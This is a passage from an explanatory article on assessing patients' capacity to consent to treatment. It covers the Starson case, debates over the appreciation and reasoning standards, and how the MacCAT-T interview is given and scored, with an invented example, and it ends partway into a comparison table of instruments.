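The Supreme Court of Canada decided a much less clear-cut case. Scott Starson had done remarkable work in physics and had been in and out of psychiatric hospitals since at least 1985, most often with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. He was in hospital under a twelve-month detention order after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. He talked about running the "Starson Corporation" from his ward, and had claimed to be the world's greatest scientist and to communicate with extraterrestrials. His doctors proposed several drugs, including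 neuroleptics and mood stabilizers. Earlier medication had reduced his delusions, but he complained that it dulled his mind and made him less creative. He refused all treatment except psychoanalysis.

The doctors found Starson incapable of making the decision, and Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board agreed. A judge overturned the Board's finding, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the judge's ruling. The Supreme Court also upheld it in 2003, by six votes to three, so Starson could refuse the drugs.

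All nine judges agreed that the law presumed Starson capable and that the test was whether he was able to appreciate the consequences, not whether he actually appreciated them. Chief Justice McLachlin, who wrote the dissent, also accepted that a patient does not lack capacity merely because he rejects a diagnosis. But she added that assessors can hardly judge an ability except by what the patient says and does, so the Board was entitled to ask what Starson actually appreciated.

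The majority noted that Starson was well aware that his brain did not function normally, but did not regard this as an illness. The dissenters replied that he did not see his difficulties as a problem to which the proposed treatment was relevant. In their view, knowing that one's mind is unusual is not enough for appreciation if one cannot see why anyone would offer medication for it.

In a passage quoted in Alexi's *Does a patient have to agree with the diagnosis*, the majority held that patients need not call their condition an illness, describe it negatively or accept the doctor's opinion about its cause. But they also held that a patient whose condition makes him unable to recognize that he is affected by its manifestations cannot appreciate the consequences of his decision. This standard is close to Grisso and Appelbaum's position and much less demanding than requiring psychiatric insight,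 which Starson lacked.

The majority also found that the Board had made a legal error, similar to ignoring Grisso and Appelbaum's impairment condition. The Board had concluded that Starson failed to appreciate the risks and benefits of treatment without asking whether the reasons for this failure showed that he was unable to appreciate them. A patient may fail to appreciate a benefit because nobody has explained it properly, or because he has weighed it differently from his doctors.

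Much of the remaining disagreement was about evidence. The majority saw no evidence that the proposed drugs were likely to improve Starson's condition, and pointed out that nobody at the hearing had asked him whether he understood that he might get worse without them. The dissenters noted that his doctors had explained this to him, and thought the Board could reasonably have reached its conclusion. The failure to ask him at the hearing was serious because the Board needed evidence to displace the presumption of capacity, and his answer would have been the most direct evidence available.

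Ontario courts still apply the test. Mondaq's *making foolish decisions does not mean the person lacks capacity* reports that a 2024 judgment, *F.L. v Oliver*, repeated both parts of the test: understanding the relevant information and appreciating the reasonably foreseeable consequences.

### Imagining how an outcome would feel

Starson had an advantage under Buchanan and Brock's definition because he had taken psychiatric medication before and knew how it made him feel. Most patients have to imagine a treatment they have never had. Buchanan and Brock had good reason to want them to try, because a patient can believe that a statement is true of her without grasping what it would mean for her life. Some writers suspect this of people with anorexia who accept that they may starve.

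Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites eight papers from 1998 to 2005 for its claim that most of us do it very poorly. If capacity required accurate forecasts, most adults would lack it for many decisions, which is reason enough to reject the requirement.

A defender of Buchanan and Brock could reply that patients only need to be able to imagine the outcomes, even if inaccurately. This standard avoids disqualifying almost everyone, but it gives assessors no clear way to tell who meets it. A talkative patient may describe life in a wheelchair vividly and be wrong about most of it, while a quieter patient may have a more accurate idea and say only that she would manage. The assessor cannot check either forecast at the time of the assessment, and has no reason to think their own is more accurate.

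Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer who declines an amputation because she feels she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. If she accepts that the ulcer will probably kill her, she appreciates her situation in Grisso and Appelbaum's sense. She may still overestimate how unhappy she would be after the operation. An assessor who required her to predict this accurately could overrule her for a mistake that a healthy person might make just as easily.

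The research on forecasting would be better used to improve what doctors tell patients. Doctors could arrange for the patient refusing an amputation to talk to people who have lived with one for several years or, if there is time, to visit a rehabilitation clinic. No one would have to assess how well she can imagine life after an amputation. She might change her mind, and if she did not, her refusal would be better informed.

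### Failing to foresee one's own incapacity

Some patients are thinking clearly when they make a decision that will soon leave them unable to make any decisions. Dernbach, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *When a Patient Is at Foreseeable Risk*, describe a patient with heart failure who repeatedly arrives at the emergency department delirious because of excess fluid. Diuretics remove the fluid and the delirium clears. The patient then refuses to keep taking them, and the fluid and delirium return. An assessor who tests the patient between episodes may find all four abilities intact.

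Dernbach and colleagues propose that such patients should also have to appreciate the risk of losing capacity. Their proposal applies when four elements are present:

- The loss is foreseeable from the disease and the patient's past behaviour.
- It could happen suddenly, within hours or days.
- It would leave the patient unable to care for or protect themselves.
- The patient's present decision to go without care leads directly to it.

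Patients would have to recognize that the risk is real and that it applies to their own future selves. Clinicians should first explain the risk, then look for signs that patients are trying to reduce it, such as using a pill organizer, arranging transport to treatment or naming someone to make decisions for them later.

The proposal has a practical motive. In some jurisdictions, a family member cannot override a refusal the patient made while capable. If a patient with kidney failure refuses dialysis and then becomes too confused to reconsider, there may be nobody with the authority to start the treatment that would restore their capacity. An assessment before the confusion begins may therefore be the last chance to discover that the patient never took the danger seriously.

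Dernbach and colleagues illustrate the proposal with three patients. A woman with severe lung disease refuses home oxygen because she smokes all day and does not want to stop. She knows that smoking may put her back in hospital or kill her, and she has named her adult child to decide for her if necessary. A man with schizophrenia refuses antipsychotic drugs because he thinks he can control the illness by fasting to cleanse his body of a substance called taraxein. He cannot see that stopping medication has repeatedly harmed him and other people. Dernbach and colleagues conclude that the woman has capacity and the man does not. Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions lead to the same conclusions.

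The remaining case is more questionable. A woman with kidney failure skips her dialysis appointments because she believes that needing emergency dialysis will get her a transplant sooner. Clinicians have repeatedly told her this is false, but she says she knows the transplant system better than they do. She also refuses to name anyone to decide for her because she doesn't trust others to follow her wishes. Dernbach and colleagues conclude that she lacks capacity and that clinicians might consider dialysis over her objection. Yet they mention no delusion, dementia or other impairment that would explain her belief. The belief is false and dangerous, and she holds it stubbornly, but without an impairment she would not fail appreciation under Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions.

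Refusal of safeguards is similarly difficult to use as evidence. Dernbach and colleagues write that if patients could reduce their risk and decline to, this strongly suggests impaired insight. The smoker could reduce her risk by giving up cigarettes and declines to, but they still find her capable because she admits what smoking may do to her. A patient can acknowledge a danger without acting on it. If assessors treated inaction as a sign of incapacity, they would come close to finding patients incapable for making choices that doctors dislike.

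Patients who have been delirious may not remember it, which makes it harder for them to believe that it will happen again. Dernbach and colleagues compare them to people who commit crimes while drunk and cannot remember it, whom many jurisdictions still hold responsible. The comparison is weak because criminal responsibility depends on whether someone deserves blame, while capacity depends on what someone is able to do. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that people can accept things about themselves that they do not remember if reliable witnesses tell them. A patient who can do this can appreciate the risk of another episode.

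*Flexibility and Innovation in Decisional Capacity Assessment*, a commentary published in response, supports the proposal. Dernbach and colleagues call the proposal an adaptation of the four-abilities model. The commentary calls it an expansion and treats the question of whether it is an exception to the model as academic. Whether it is an exception depends on which part of the proposal one means. Under a statute like Ontario's, delirium within a few days is already a reasonably foreseeable consequence of refusing dialysis, so asking patients about it adds little. Finding a patient incapable because of a false belief that no impairment explains would be a much larger change.

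The commentary also notes that Appelbaum and Grisso developed their criteria to protect patients from overprotective doctors, and that limiting patients' rights because of a future loss of capacity would not have served that purpose. Dernbach and colleagues acknowledge that the extra scrutiny could make it easier to find patients incapable. They add that researchers still need to establish whether different clinicians would reach the same verdict about the same patient.

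## Reasoning from the information to a choice

A patient can understand the facts about her illness and believe that they apply to her, yet be unable to use them to reach a decision. Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences and make a choice consistent with that comparison. It does not require true beliefs. Berg and colleagues give the example of a patient who refuses a treatment because he thinks it would shrink him to microscopic size. Since he does not want that to happen, his refusal is logical and he can score well for reasoning, although his false belief counts against him under appreciation.

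### The four operations

Assessors who use the MacCAT-T check whether the patient mentions consequences of an option, compares one option with another, works out everyday consequences that nobody has disclosed, and makes a choice consistent with their stated reasons.

Consider again Appelbaum's 75-year-old patient with the gangrenous foot, who would rather die whole than have her leg amputated below the knee. Her internist of 15 years thinks she has become more confused over the past year and now seems depressed. Appelbaum does not record an interview with her, but suppose she gave one of these answers for each operation:

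| Operation | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning consequences | "If I keep the foot, the infection will probably kill me." | "If I keep the foot, I keep the foot." |
| Comparing options | "The operation might give me a few more years, but in a wheelchair. Without it I'd die sooner, but in one piece." | "I don't like operations." |
| Working out everyday consequences | "My flat is on the third floor, so I'd have to move." | "I'd go home and carry on as before." |
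| Choosing consistently | She says that dying with her body intact matters more to her than living longer, and refuses. | She says that she wants above all to see her granddaughter marry next summer, and refuses. |

"I don't like operations" is a good reason, but it concerns only one option. To compare the two options, the patient would have to say how the operation is better or worse than living with the infection.

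It is harder for the woman to give the answer about her third-floor flat just by repeating the surgeon, because the surgeon never mentioned stairs. She has to combine the medical facts with what she knows about her home. Some people find this difficult because they cannot picture a situation they have never been in. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) suggests giving such people a concrete experience of the options. For example, the woman could try getting around in a wheelchair before the assessor asks her again.

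Her remark about the wedding seems inconsistent with refusing, but the assessor should point out the conflict before lowering her rating for reasoning. She may reply that her heart is failing and she doesn't expect to live until summer either way, in which case her choice makes sense. If she expects to attend because she thinks her foot will heal, her choice follows from her belief, and the problem is with appreciation. Her reasoning has failed only if she accepts that refusing will probably cause her to miss the wedding, still wants to attend it above all else, and cannot say why she is refusing. Her choice has to fit only her own reasons, even if other people disagree with them.

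Many people with dementia find these tasks hard. In a study by Kato and colleagues, Alzheimer's patients averaged 0.7 out of 2 for comparing options and 0.9 out of 2 for generating consequences.

The MacArthur researchers' earlier research interview, built around a hypothetical treatment decision, tested eight abilities. Two of them resembled school exercises and are not among the four operations. One was inferring that A is the largest if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, and the other was telling which of two probabilities is greater. A patient can decide about an amputation without solving the first kind of problem, but being able to tell a 5 percent risk from a 50 percent one may matter a good deal.

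### Why the standard is low

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 out of 100 die. The two statements mean the same thing, but people are more willing to have the operation when told the survival rate. Psychologists have found such framing effects many times, in doctors as well as patients. A perfectly rational person would make the same choice after either statement. If capacity required perfect rationality, many healthy adults would lack it whenever a decision involved risk.

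The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that writers on capacity leave the standard of reasoning vague for this reason. They may ask patients to weigh risks and benefits, or to draw conclusions that follow from their premises, but they do not specify how well patients must do this. Assessors therefore have to judge difficult cases one at a time.

Appelbaum argues that only patients at the very bottom of the performance curve should count as incompetent, because a democracy presumes that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions. The MacArthur researchers similarly classed a score as impaired only if it fell in the lowest 5 percent of their whole sample. Such a cut-off guarantees that most people pass, even if people in general reason badly, so passing doesn't prove that someone reasons well. The cut-off is still fair to patients, because healthy adults often base major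 decisions on poor arguments without losing the right to decide.

A low standard for reasoning accepts some patients as capable even though their choice depends on the surgeon's wording. The best remedy is a better disclosure, in which the surgeon gives both the number who survive and the number who die, then asks again. A patient who changes her answer is not incapable, but she probably needs more discussion before anyone acts on either answer.

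A demanding standard would also give assessors more opportunities to judge a patient's reasoning by whether her choice seems reasonable to them. An assessor who thinks it foolish to refuse an amputation may notice gaps in the patient's argument that they would have overlooked if she had agreed to it. Berg and her co-authors acknowledge this danger, though they know of no evidence that assessors misuse the reasoning standard more than the standards for the other abilities.

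### Silence, intuition and following advice

Assessors can credit only the reasoning that patients reveal. If the woman refuses the amputation and says "that's my business", she scores the same for comparing the options as a patient who could not compare them. But she may have a reason that she doesn't want in her medical notes, such as a debt or a quarrel with her son. For this reason, Kane and colleagues treat reasoning and giving coherent reasons as separate abilities. *Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021) adds that a patient who has not understood the facts cannot give coherent reasons either. So when a patient gives no reasons, the assessor cannot tell from this which ability has failed, or whether any has.

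A good interviewer can often tell whether a patient is unwilling or unable to give reasons, which the scores do not show. Appelbaum recommends telling patients the purpose of the evaluation, although they need not consent to it. Once the woman learns that someone else could make the decision if she stays silent, she may explain herself, perhaps to her internist instead of a stranger. The assessor can also leave her motives aside and ask what will happen to her foot and how she would manage at home. If she answers well and keeps only her motives private, the assessor has little reason to doubt her reasoning. If she says nothing at all, the assessor learns very little, and the presumption of capacity should count in her favour unless there is other evidence against it.

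Other patients are willing to explain but have little to say. Breden and Vollmann (2004), in *The Cognitive Based Approach of Capacity Assessment in Psychiatry*, argue that people do not normally analyse every option and compare it with a set of preferences. Much of the process is unconscious, so a patient may be unable to name the steps behind a choice that makes sense in the context of her life. The woman might say only that she can't see herself without her leg.

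A patient who made up her mind without listing consequences or comparing the options can still do both when asked, so the interview partly accommodates her. But another patient could choose on a whim, invent an explanation afterwards and receive full marks. The interview tests whether patients can reason about the decision, which is what capacity requires, and not whether they reached their choice by reasoning. Breden and Vollmann's objection is strongest for patients who know what they want but struggle to put it into words. An assessor can make the comparison easier for them by describing an ordinary day after each option and asking which they would prefer.

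Many patients say they will do whatever their doctor thinks best. This can be a well-reasoned decision. A woman with an infected foot might argue that her internist has never misled her in 15 years and knows far more about infected feet than she does. She would be comparing sources of advice instead of treatments. She would still need to know that she was agreeing to have her leg removed.

To find out whether a patient is delegating the decision or is confused, an assessor can ask why she trusts this doctor, what she would do if two doctors disagreed, and whether she would refuse anything the doctor might recommend. A patient who can only repeat that the doctor knows best may be unable to follow the discussion. The standard questions do not cover these points. Doctors also seldom question the capacity of patients who agree with them, so an assessor may never meet the patients whose deference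 hides poor reasoning.

A person who follows a relative's advice may also be under pressure. "My daughter wants me to have it" may mean that the woman cares about her daughter's feelings or that she is afraid of her. Pressure makes consent involuntary, but this is different from incapacity, and none of the four operations would reveal it. The assessor should therefore speak to the woman alone. The boundary between pressure and incapacity is difficult in law too. Kane and colleagues dropped a category for vulnerability to other people's influence because its relation to the legal concept of undue influence was too complex.

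### "Rational manipulation" and "use or weigh"

American legal writing on competence usually describes reasoning as "rational manipulation of information", while the phrase in the Mental Capacity Act is "use or weigh". Some writers have assumed that the two phrases mean the same thing, but Kane and colleagues call this a conjecture. They analysed 131 judgments to find out how judges applied the Act, nearly all from the Court of Protection, the specialist court for mental capacity in England and Wales. They sorted the explanations that judges and expert witnesses gave for finding that someone could or could not make a decision.

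Of the 372 passages that explicitly concerned using or weighing information, 45 percent were about appreciation and 32 percent about reasoning. The rest were about imagining unfamiliar options (11 percent), caring about the relevant issues (8 percent) and deciding on impulse (4 percent). "Use or weigh" is therefore much broader than "rational manipulation". The man who fears shrinking manipulates his information rationally, but an English judge could easily find that he cannot use it, because a delusion prevents him from applying the facts to himself.

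These percentages are approximate, since 42 percent of all the passages were not linked to any of the Act's criteria. The breadth of "use or weigh" still matters because so many decisions depend on it. *Taking capacity seriously?*, a study of ten years of disputes before the same court, found that inability to retain information or communicate never decided a case. Kim and colleagues point out that one assessor can describe a problem as a failure to understand and another can describe it as a failure to use or weigh. They propose limiting "understand" to grasping information and stating exactly which ability is missing under "use or weigh". This would make assessments easier to challenge, because a note that a patient "cannot weigh the information" could otherwise refer to many different problems.

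American lawyers have disagreed about "rational" as well. In *United States v. Charters* (1987), a federal appeals court wanted patients to follow a rational process and give rational reasons. Benjamin Freedman, writing in 1981, required acceptable premises and a conclusion related to them. Berg and her co-authors accept any premises, even false ones, if the conclusion follows from them. One of the English judges came close to their view when finding that a woman had rational reasons: "When I say rational, I do not necessarily say they are good reasons".

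Berg and her co-authors were unsure whether the law should require reasoning at all. In the MacArthur study, adding reasoning to understanding and appreciation identified impairment in a further 6.7 percent of the patients with schizophrenia, 5.4 percent of those with depression and none of those with angina. Berg's group suggested that a legislature worried about misuse could reserve the requirement for risky or complicated decisions. They argued that if only one option is best for a patient, the chance of choosing wrongly rises from 50 percent with two options to 75 percent with four. Those figures assume that the patient chooses at random, but more options do give a patient more to compare.

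### Memory and executive function

Planning, switching between ideas and holding back a first response are executive functions, the skills that control other thinking. Comparing two treatments seems to require these skills and enough memory to keep one treatment in mind while considering the other.

Studies of patients partly support this. *Shades of grey*, a paper on alcohol-related brain damage, cites research in which poor memory and executive function predicted impaired decision-making in people with Alzheimer's disease or traumatic brain injury. But Breden and Vollmann cite a study of dementia patients that found no significant correlation between MacCAT-T results and neuropsychological tests. They infer that cognitive abilities are necessary for capacity but not sufficient. This may be true, but the lack of correlation is poor evidence for it, because if the tests measured abilities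 that capacity requires, patients who did worse on them should have tended to do worse on the MacCAT-T too.

Most of these findings concern capacity as a whole rather than reasoning in particular. In Kato and colleagues' study, average reasoning scores fell only from 4.0 out of 8 in patients with very mild dementia to 3.4 in those with moderate dementia, while understanding scores fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 6. Reasoning may depend less than understanding does on the memory that Alzheimer's disease impairs, but only eight patients had moderate dementia.

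In schizophrenia, disordered thinking seems to matter more directly. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) tested the interview on 40 recently hospitalized patients and 40 people without mental illness, and linked poor performance to disorganized thought, hallucinations and disorientation. Appelbaum notes that the cognitive functions most closely related to capacity differ between schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, so no single test of memory or planning can replace asking patients about the decision itself.

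Reasoning may also improve with practice. In a secure psychiatric hospital, patients with psychosis attended metacognitive training, a course on recognizing errors in one's own thinking. According to *Effects of group metacognitive training (MCT) on mental capacity and functioning*, their reasoning scores improved on the MacCAT-T and a related interview about fitness to stand trial, but their appreciation scores did not.

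People with damage to the frontal lobes, which support executive function, can be especially hard to assess. Some can discuss a risk sensibly in a quiet room and then ignore it when tempted or hurried. *Shades of grey* cites a study suggesting that they know about their difficulties in the abstract but cannot use this knowledge when making real decisions. Kane and colleagues warn that impulsive decision-making may show only in real situations.

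English judges have not settled how such problems fit the Act. In a 2012 case, *A, B and C v X & Z*, the judge relied heavily on a man's declining executive function without connecting it to the Act's wording. Two years later, in *NCC v PB and TB*, the court tied an executive deficit to an inability to "use or weigh" information, but the connection remained unclear. For a patient like this, an assessor needs evidence from outside the interview. Appelbaum suggests asking relatives and nurses, who may have seen how the patient makes decisions outside a test.

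## How the MacCAT-T interview is given and scored

The MacCAT-T tests all four abilities in one conversation about a treatment the patient's doctors have proposed. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi introduced it to clinicians in *The MacCAT-T*, and Grisso and Appelbaum's 1998 book is its manual. The interview is semi-structured, meaning the manual sets the topics and scoring while the assessor chooses facts and wording to suit the patient. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a review of research on older adults, found the MacCAT-T in 22 articles, more than any other measure.

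### Preparing the disclosure

The disclosure has to describe the particular patient's illness and options, so a printed form can't supply it. Before the interview, the assessor takes the diagnosis, main symptoms, proposed treatment and alternatives from the chart and turns them into short statements that the patient can paraphrase.

The treatment discussed can be a psychological therapy as well as a drug or an operation. In *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder*, trainee psychologists explained the course of personality disorder and its effects on thinking, behaviour and everyday functioning. They then described group and individual therapy and the risks and benefits of each.

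Some researchers ask every participant to imagine having the same illness, which makes scores easier to compare. This can work for testing understanding, but it weakens the test of appreciation, because someone imagining that they have heart disease cannot be in denial about it. *Assessment of decisional capacity* notes that the MacCAT-T assumes that the person being interviewed is ill and has a treatment decision to make.

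### From the first fact to the final choice

The assessor first tells the patient about their illness. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in a secure hospital, psychiatrists told each patient about their symptoms and diagnosis before mentioning treatment. After each part of the disclosure, the assessor asks the patient to explain it back, so a patient with a poor memory has to remember only a few facts at a time.

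*Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia* describes a consent conversation based on this structure for patients deciding about a lumbar puncture. Doctors were also told to invite questions after each part and to offer frequent breaks.

If the patient omits a fact or gets it wrong, the assessor explains it again and asks again. If the patient can state the fact but does not believe it, the assessor does not explain it again and takes up the disbelief in the next part of the interview.

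To assess appreciation, the assessor asks whether the patient agrees that the diagnosis and symptoms apply to them, and whether they think the treatment might do them some good. A patient can say yes to both and still refuse the treatment. Some patients will agree out of politeness unless the assessor openly invites disagreement, for example by saying "That is what your doctors think. Do you have any reason to doubt it?"

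When a patient disagrees, the assessor has to ask why, because the score depends on the answer. Breden and Vollmann write that patients who give a reasonable explanation for differing from their doctor receive full credit. They lose marks only if the explanation rests on illogical, bizarre or delusional premises. A woman who doubts that she has bipolar disorder because two earlier psychiatrists diagnosed something else can score as well as one who accepts the diagnosis.

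The assessor then asks which option the patient prefers and how they arrived at it. Follow-up questions cover what makes this option better than the others and how each would affect the patient's daily life at home or at work. The answers let the patient show the four operations of reasoning. At the end, the assessor asks for the decision again, because patients sometimes change their minds while explaining themselves and the final choice has to follow from the reasons they have given.

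Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, and several other sources estimate that the MacCAT-T takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* gives 20 to 25 minutes, and Breden and Vollmann give about 30. Complicated treatments take longer to explain, and the assessor also needs time to prepare.

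The interview can be done by telephone. For *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, researchers in Germany telephoned patients who had consented to treatment but had not yet started it. Patients can't answer by nodding, pointing or using a letter board over the telephone, so this method suits only those who can speak without much difficulty.

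### Turning answers into scores

The assessor writes down the answers, word for word if possible, and rates each one 2 (adequate), 1 (partly adequate) or 0 (inadequate). A colleague can later read what the patient said and may rate it differently.

Understanding has three parts: the disorder, the treatment, and the benefits and risks. The assessor rates every fact, averages the ratings within each part, and adds the three averages for a score from 0 to 6. Averaging keeps this range the same regardless of how many facts each part contains.

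Averaging also treats every fact as equally important. A patient might be able to explain everything about an operation except that it could kill her. If that risk is one of four facts in its part, she loses half a point and scores 5.5 out of 6. An assessor who looked only at the score would probably think she had understood very well.

The score for each of the other abilities is the sum of its ratings. Appreciation has two ratings, one for the disorder and one for the treatment's possible benefit, so its score runs from 0 to 4. Reasoning has one rating for each of its four operations and runs from 0 to 8, while expressing a choice has a single rating from 0 to 2, according to Kato and colleagues.

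### An invented case

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 63 and in hospital with severe depression. Her psychiatrist recommends an antidepressant tablet and has prepared four facts for each part of the disclosure.

She explains that she has depression and that it has stopped her sleeping and eating, and she scores 2 for each fact. She scores 1 for each of two vaguer answers. She knows she has lost weight but does not realize that this is becoming dangerous, and she says the illness could last "a bit longer" without treatment, when the psychiatrist had said many months.

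She correctly explains that she would take one tablet every morning, that it would take several weeks to work, and that she would keep taking it for at least six months after she recovers. At first she thought it would work overnight, but she answered correctly after a second explanation, and the psychiatrist gives her credit for that answer. She explains the likely benefit to her mood and the risk of nausea well, but is less clear about the return of her appetite and the risk that her blood sodium could fall and make her confused.

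Mrs Hale agrees that she is depressed. When asked whether the tablet might help, she says it cannot, because her stomach has died and nothing she swallows can reach the rest of her body. She scores 0 for this answer. If she had said that the same drug did nothing for her during an earlier depression, she would have scored 2, even though her prediction about the tablet would have been the same.

She refuses the tablet, saying that it would make her feel sick and that she would stay as she is without it. She says little about how the two options compare or how either would affect her life at home. But her choice is consistent with her reasons, because refusing makes sense if the tablet can only cause nausea.

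| Part of the interview | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the disorder | 2, 2, 1, 1 | mean 1.5 |
| Understanding the treatment | 2, 2, 2, 2 | mean 2.0 |
| Understanding benefits and risks | 2, 1, 2, 1 | mean 1.5 |
| **Understanding** | 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 | **5.0 of 6** |
| **Appreciation** | disorder 2, benefit of treatment 0 | **2 of 4** |
| **Reasoning** | consequences 2, comparison 1, everyday consequences 1, consistency 2 | **6 of 8** |
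| **Expressing a choice** | 2 | **2 of 2** |

### Why there is no total

Adding the four scores would hide the most important thing Mrs Hale said, that her stomach has died. Her total would be 15 out of 20, which looks fairly good, and a patient with the same delusion who answered every other question perfectly would score 18.

Suppose another invented patient, Mr Dunn, also scores 15 in total. He accepts his diagnosis and thinks the tablet may well help him (4 for appreciation), but he forgets several of the facts (4 for understanding) and compares the options poorly (5 for reasoning). He states his choice clearly (2). A slower explanation and a written summary might be all he needs. These would not help Mrs Hale, who already knows what the tablet is supposed to do.

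In the four-abilities model, strength in one ability generally cannot make up for weakness in another, but adding the scores into a total would let it do so. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, write that a patient who has too little of any one ability may be unable to make the decision. Bilanakis and colleagues likewise avoided totals in their analysis, because a low score in one area could suggest incapacity however high the others were.

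A total score would also weight the abilities arbitrarily. Reasoning would contribute 40 percent of the total and expressing a choice 10 percent, because reasoning has four items and choice has one. Yet Berg and her co-authors found that American law required reasoning less often than any of the other abilities. The Wisconsin court held in 1994 that the state's law did not require a patient to appreciate the illness. Under such a law, a total would include appreciation points that have no bearing on the legal question, whereas an assessor with separate scores can set those points aside.

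The MacCAT-T manual provides neither a total score nor a threshold for incompetence, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health*, which compared the MacCAT-T with another instrument. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a summary sheet on a Canadian university's website, wrongly says that the assessor calculates a total and that a lower total means less ability to consent.

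Patients with different problems can get the same score even on a single ability. Mrs Hale scored 2 out of 4 for appreciation because she fully accepted her illness but had a delusion about its treatment. A patient who was half convinced of both would also score 2. A clinician reporting the results should therefore include the rating for each item, and the patient's own words wherever a rating is low.

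### Why there is no pass mark

Grisso and Appelbaum did not set a pass mark for each ability either, although this would avoid the problems of adding the scores together. Bilanakis and colleagues report that Grisso and Appelbaum wanted assessors to consider the demands and consequences of the particular decision as well as the patient's abilities. A single pass mark would be too strict for some decisions or too lenient for others. For example, a score of 4 for understanding may be high enough for choosing between two skin creams but too low for choosing experimental brain surgery.

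The scores also depend on how the doctor writes the disclosure. If there were a single pass mark, one patient could keep the right to decide while another of equal ability lost it, because their doctors had described the facts differently.

A further reason would apply even if all disclosures were the same. Hindmarch and colleagues call the yes-or-no judgment about capacity ultimately normative. Someone has to decide how much ability is enough for a person to keep control of a decision, and even a very precise measurement of that ability doesn't settle the question.

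Grisso and Appelbaum therefore told clinicians to interpret the scores together with their own observations, a mental status examination and the patient's history. The interviewers in the study of offenders scored the MacCAT-T and then recorded a separate decision about whether each man was competent. Other researchers have nevertheless proposed cut-off scores, mainly because they need to sort patients into groups.

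Because the MacCAT-T has no cutoff score for capacity, two clinicians can agree on every rating and still disagree about whether the patient has capacity. The two psychiatrists in the Candura case similarly attributed their disagreement to philosophy. But the MacCAT-T makes clear what the clinicians disagree about. If both give Mrs Hale 0 for her belief about the tablet, they agree on what she believes and can discuss whether that belief should prevent her from making the decision herself.

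There would probably be little argument in her case, because her refusal rests on a delusion caused by her illness and she is losing weight dangerously. The finding would apply only to the tablet, though. If her psychiatrist offered a treatment she did not have to swallow, such as electroconvulsive therapy, the belief about her stomach might no longer matter. The psychiatrist would have to prepare a new disclosure and ask her again.

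### The 1997 trial

For the first trial of the interview, Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi matched 40 hospital patients with 40 people from the community who had no mental illness. The patients had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also involves severe mood disturbances. They took part within eight days of admission, after 4.2 days on average.

To measure inter-rater reliability, two research assistants and one of the authors rated the answers of 20 patients and 20 community participants. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports intraclass correlations of 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. A correlation of 1 means that all raters gave each person the same score. The correlations for individual items ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

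These figures are high, but the choice of participants and raters may have raised them. An intraclass correlation tends to rise when the people being rated differ widely, and this group included both acutely ill patients and healthy volunteers. The raters included one of the tool's inventors, so clinicians who have only the manual might agree less. Later studies have mostly been reassuring, including the Greek one, in which three psychiatrists scoring the same interviews agreed almost perfectly.

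Appreciation unsurprisingly had the lowest figure, because the rater has to decide whether a patient's explanation for a disbelief is reasonable, whereas a paraphrase can be compared with a written fact. Breden and Vollmann object that this decision requires a substantial value judgment by the clinician, which no formal logic can replace. Good agreement between raters suggests that the rating depends less on the individual clinician than one might fear, but it does not answer their objection, because clinicians with similar training may share the same values.

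The patients did significantly worse than the community participants on understanding and reasoning. The comparison is most informative about these two abilities, because a person without a mental illness has no diagnosis to accept or deny. Many patients still did as well as the community participants, which supports the rule that a diagnosis of schizophrenia is not enough to show incapacity.

Bilanakis and colleagues reprint the distribution of the 40 patients' scores. For understanding, 13 patients scored above 5 out of 6, another 14 scored above 4, and the remaining 13 scored 4 or lower. Appreciation scores were much less evenly spread, with 31 patients scoring the full 4 points and seven scoring 2 or fewer, including one with none. For reasoning, 21 patients scored at least 6 out of 8 and six scored 0 or 1, although the reprinted percentages for this ability add up to only 91%.

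The high appreciation scores in the American trial, where 78 percent of patients received full marks, may partly reflect when the patients were interviewed. Bilanakis and colleagues interviewed 39 psychiatric inpatients in Greece within 72 hours of admission, and only 38.5 percent received full marks for appreciation. They suggest that a few more days of intensive treatment had helped the American patients acknowledge their illness. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in their diagnoses, and most of the Greek patients were in hospital against their will.

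In the 1997 trial, the overall severity of a patient's symptoms predicted performance much less well than particular symptoms such as disorganized thinking. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* gives the correlations between severity and scores as −0.13 for reasoning, −0.10 for appreciation and −0.20 for expressing a choice. It also lists −0.7 for understanding, but this is so far from the others that it is probably a misprint for −0.07. Among the Greek patients, severity correlated more strongly with appreciation (about −0.54), but this still leaves most of the variation in their scores unexplained.

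## Other capacity instruments and how well they measure

By March 2024, researchers had published 23 instruments for assessing consent to treatment, including the MacCAT-T, according to *Assessment of decisional capacity*. Most are based on the four abilities, but only six test all four and also let the assessor discuss the patient's actual decision. The reviewers could not obtain one of the six, the Dundrum Capacity Ladders, even after writing to its developers.

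Interviews vary in how they test all four abilities, not only appreciation. To test reasoning, some assessors look for a comparison of risks and benefits, and others look for a logical justification of the final decision. A test of understanding may require the patient to explain the facts or only to repeat the assessor's words. Most assessors test the ability to express a choice by asking for the decision, but some also record whether the patient would rather have someone else make it.

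### Six instruments compared

| Instrument | Decision discussed | What it covers | Questions and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCAT-CR | The study the person may join | All four abilities | Questions adapted to the study; answers rated 0 to 2 |
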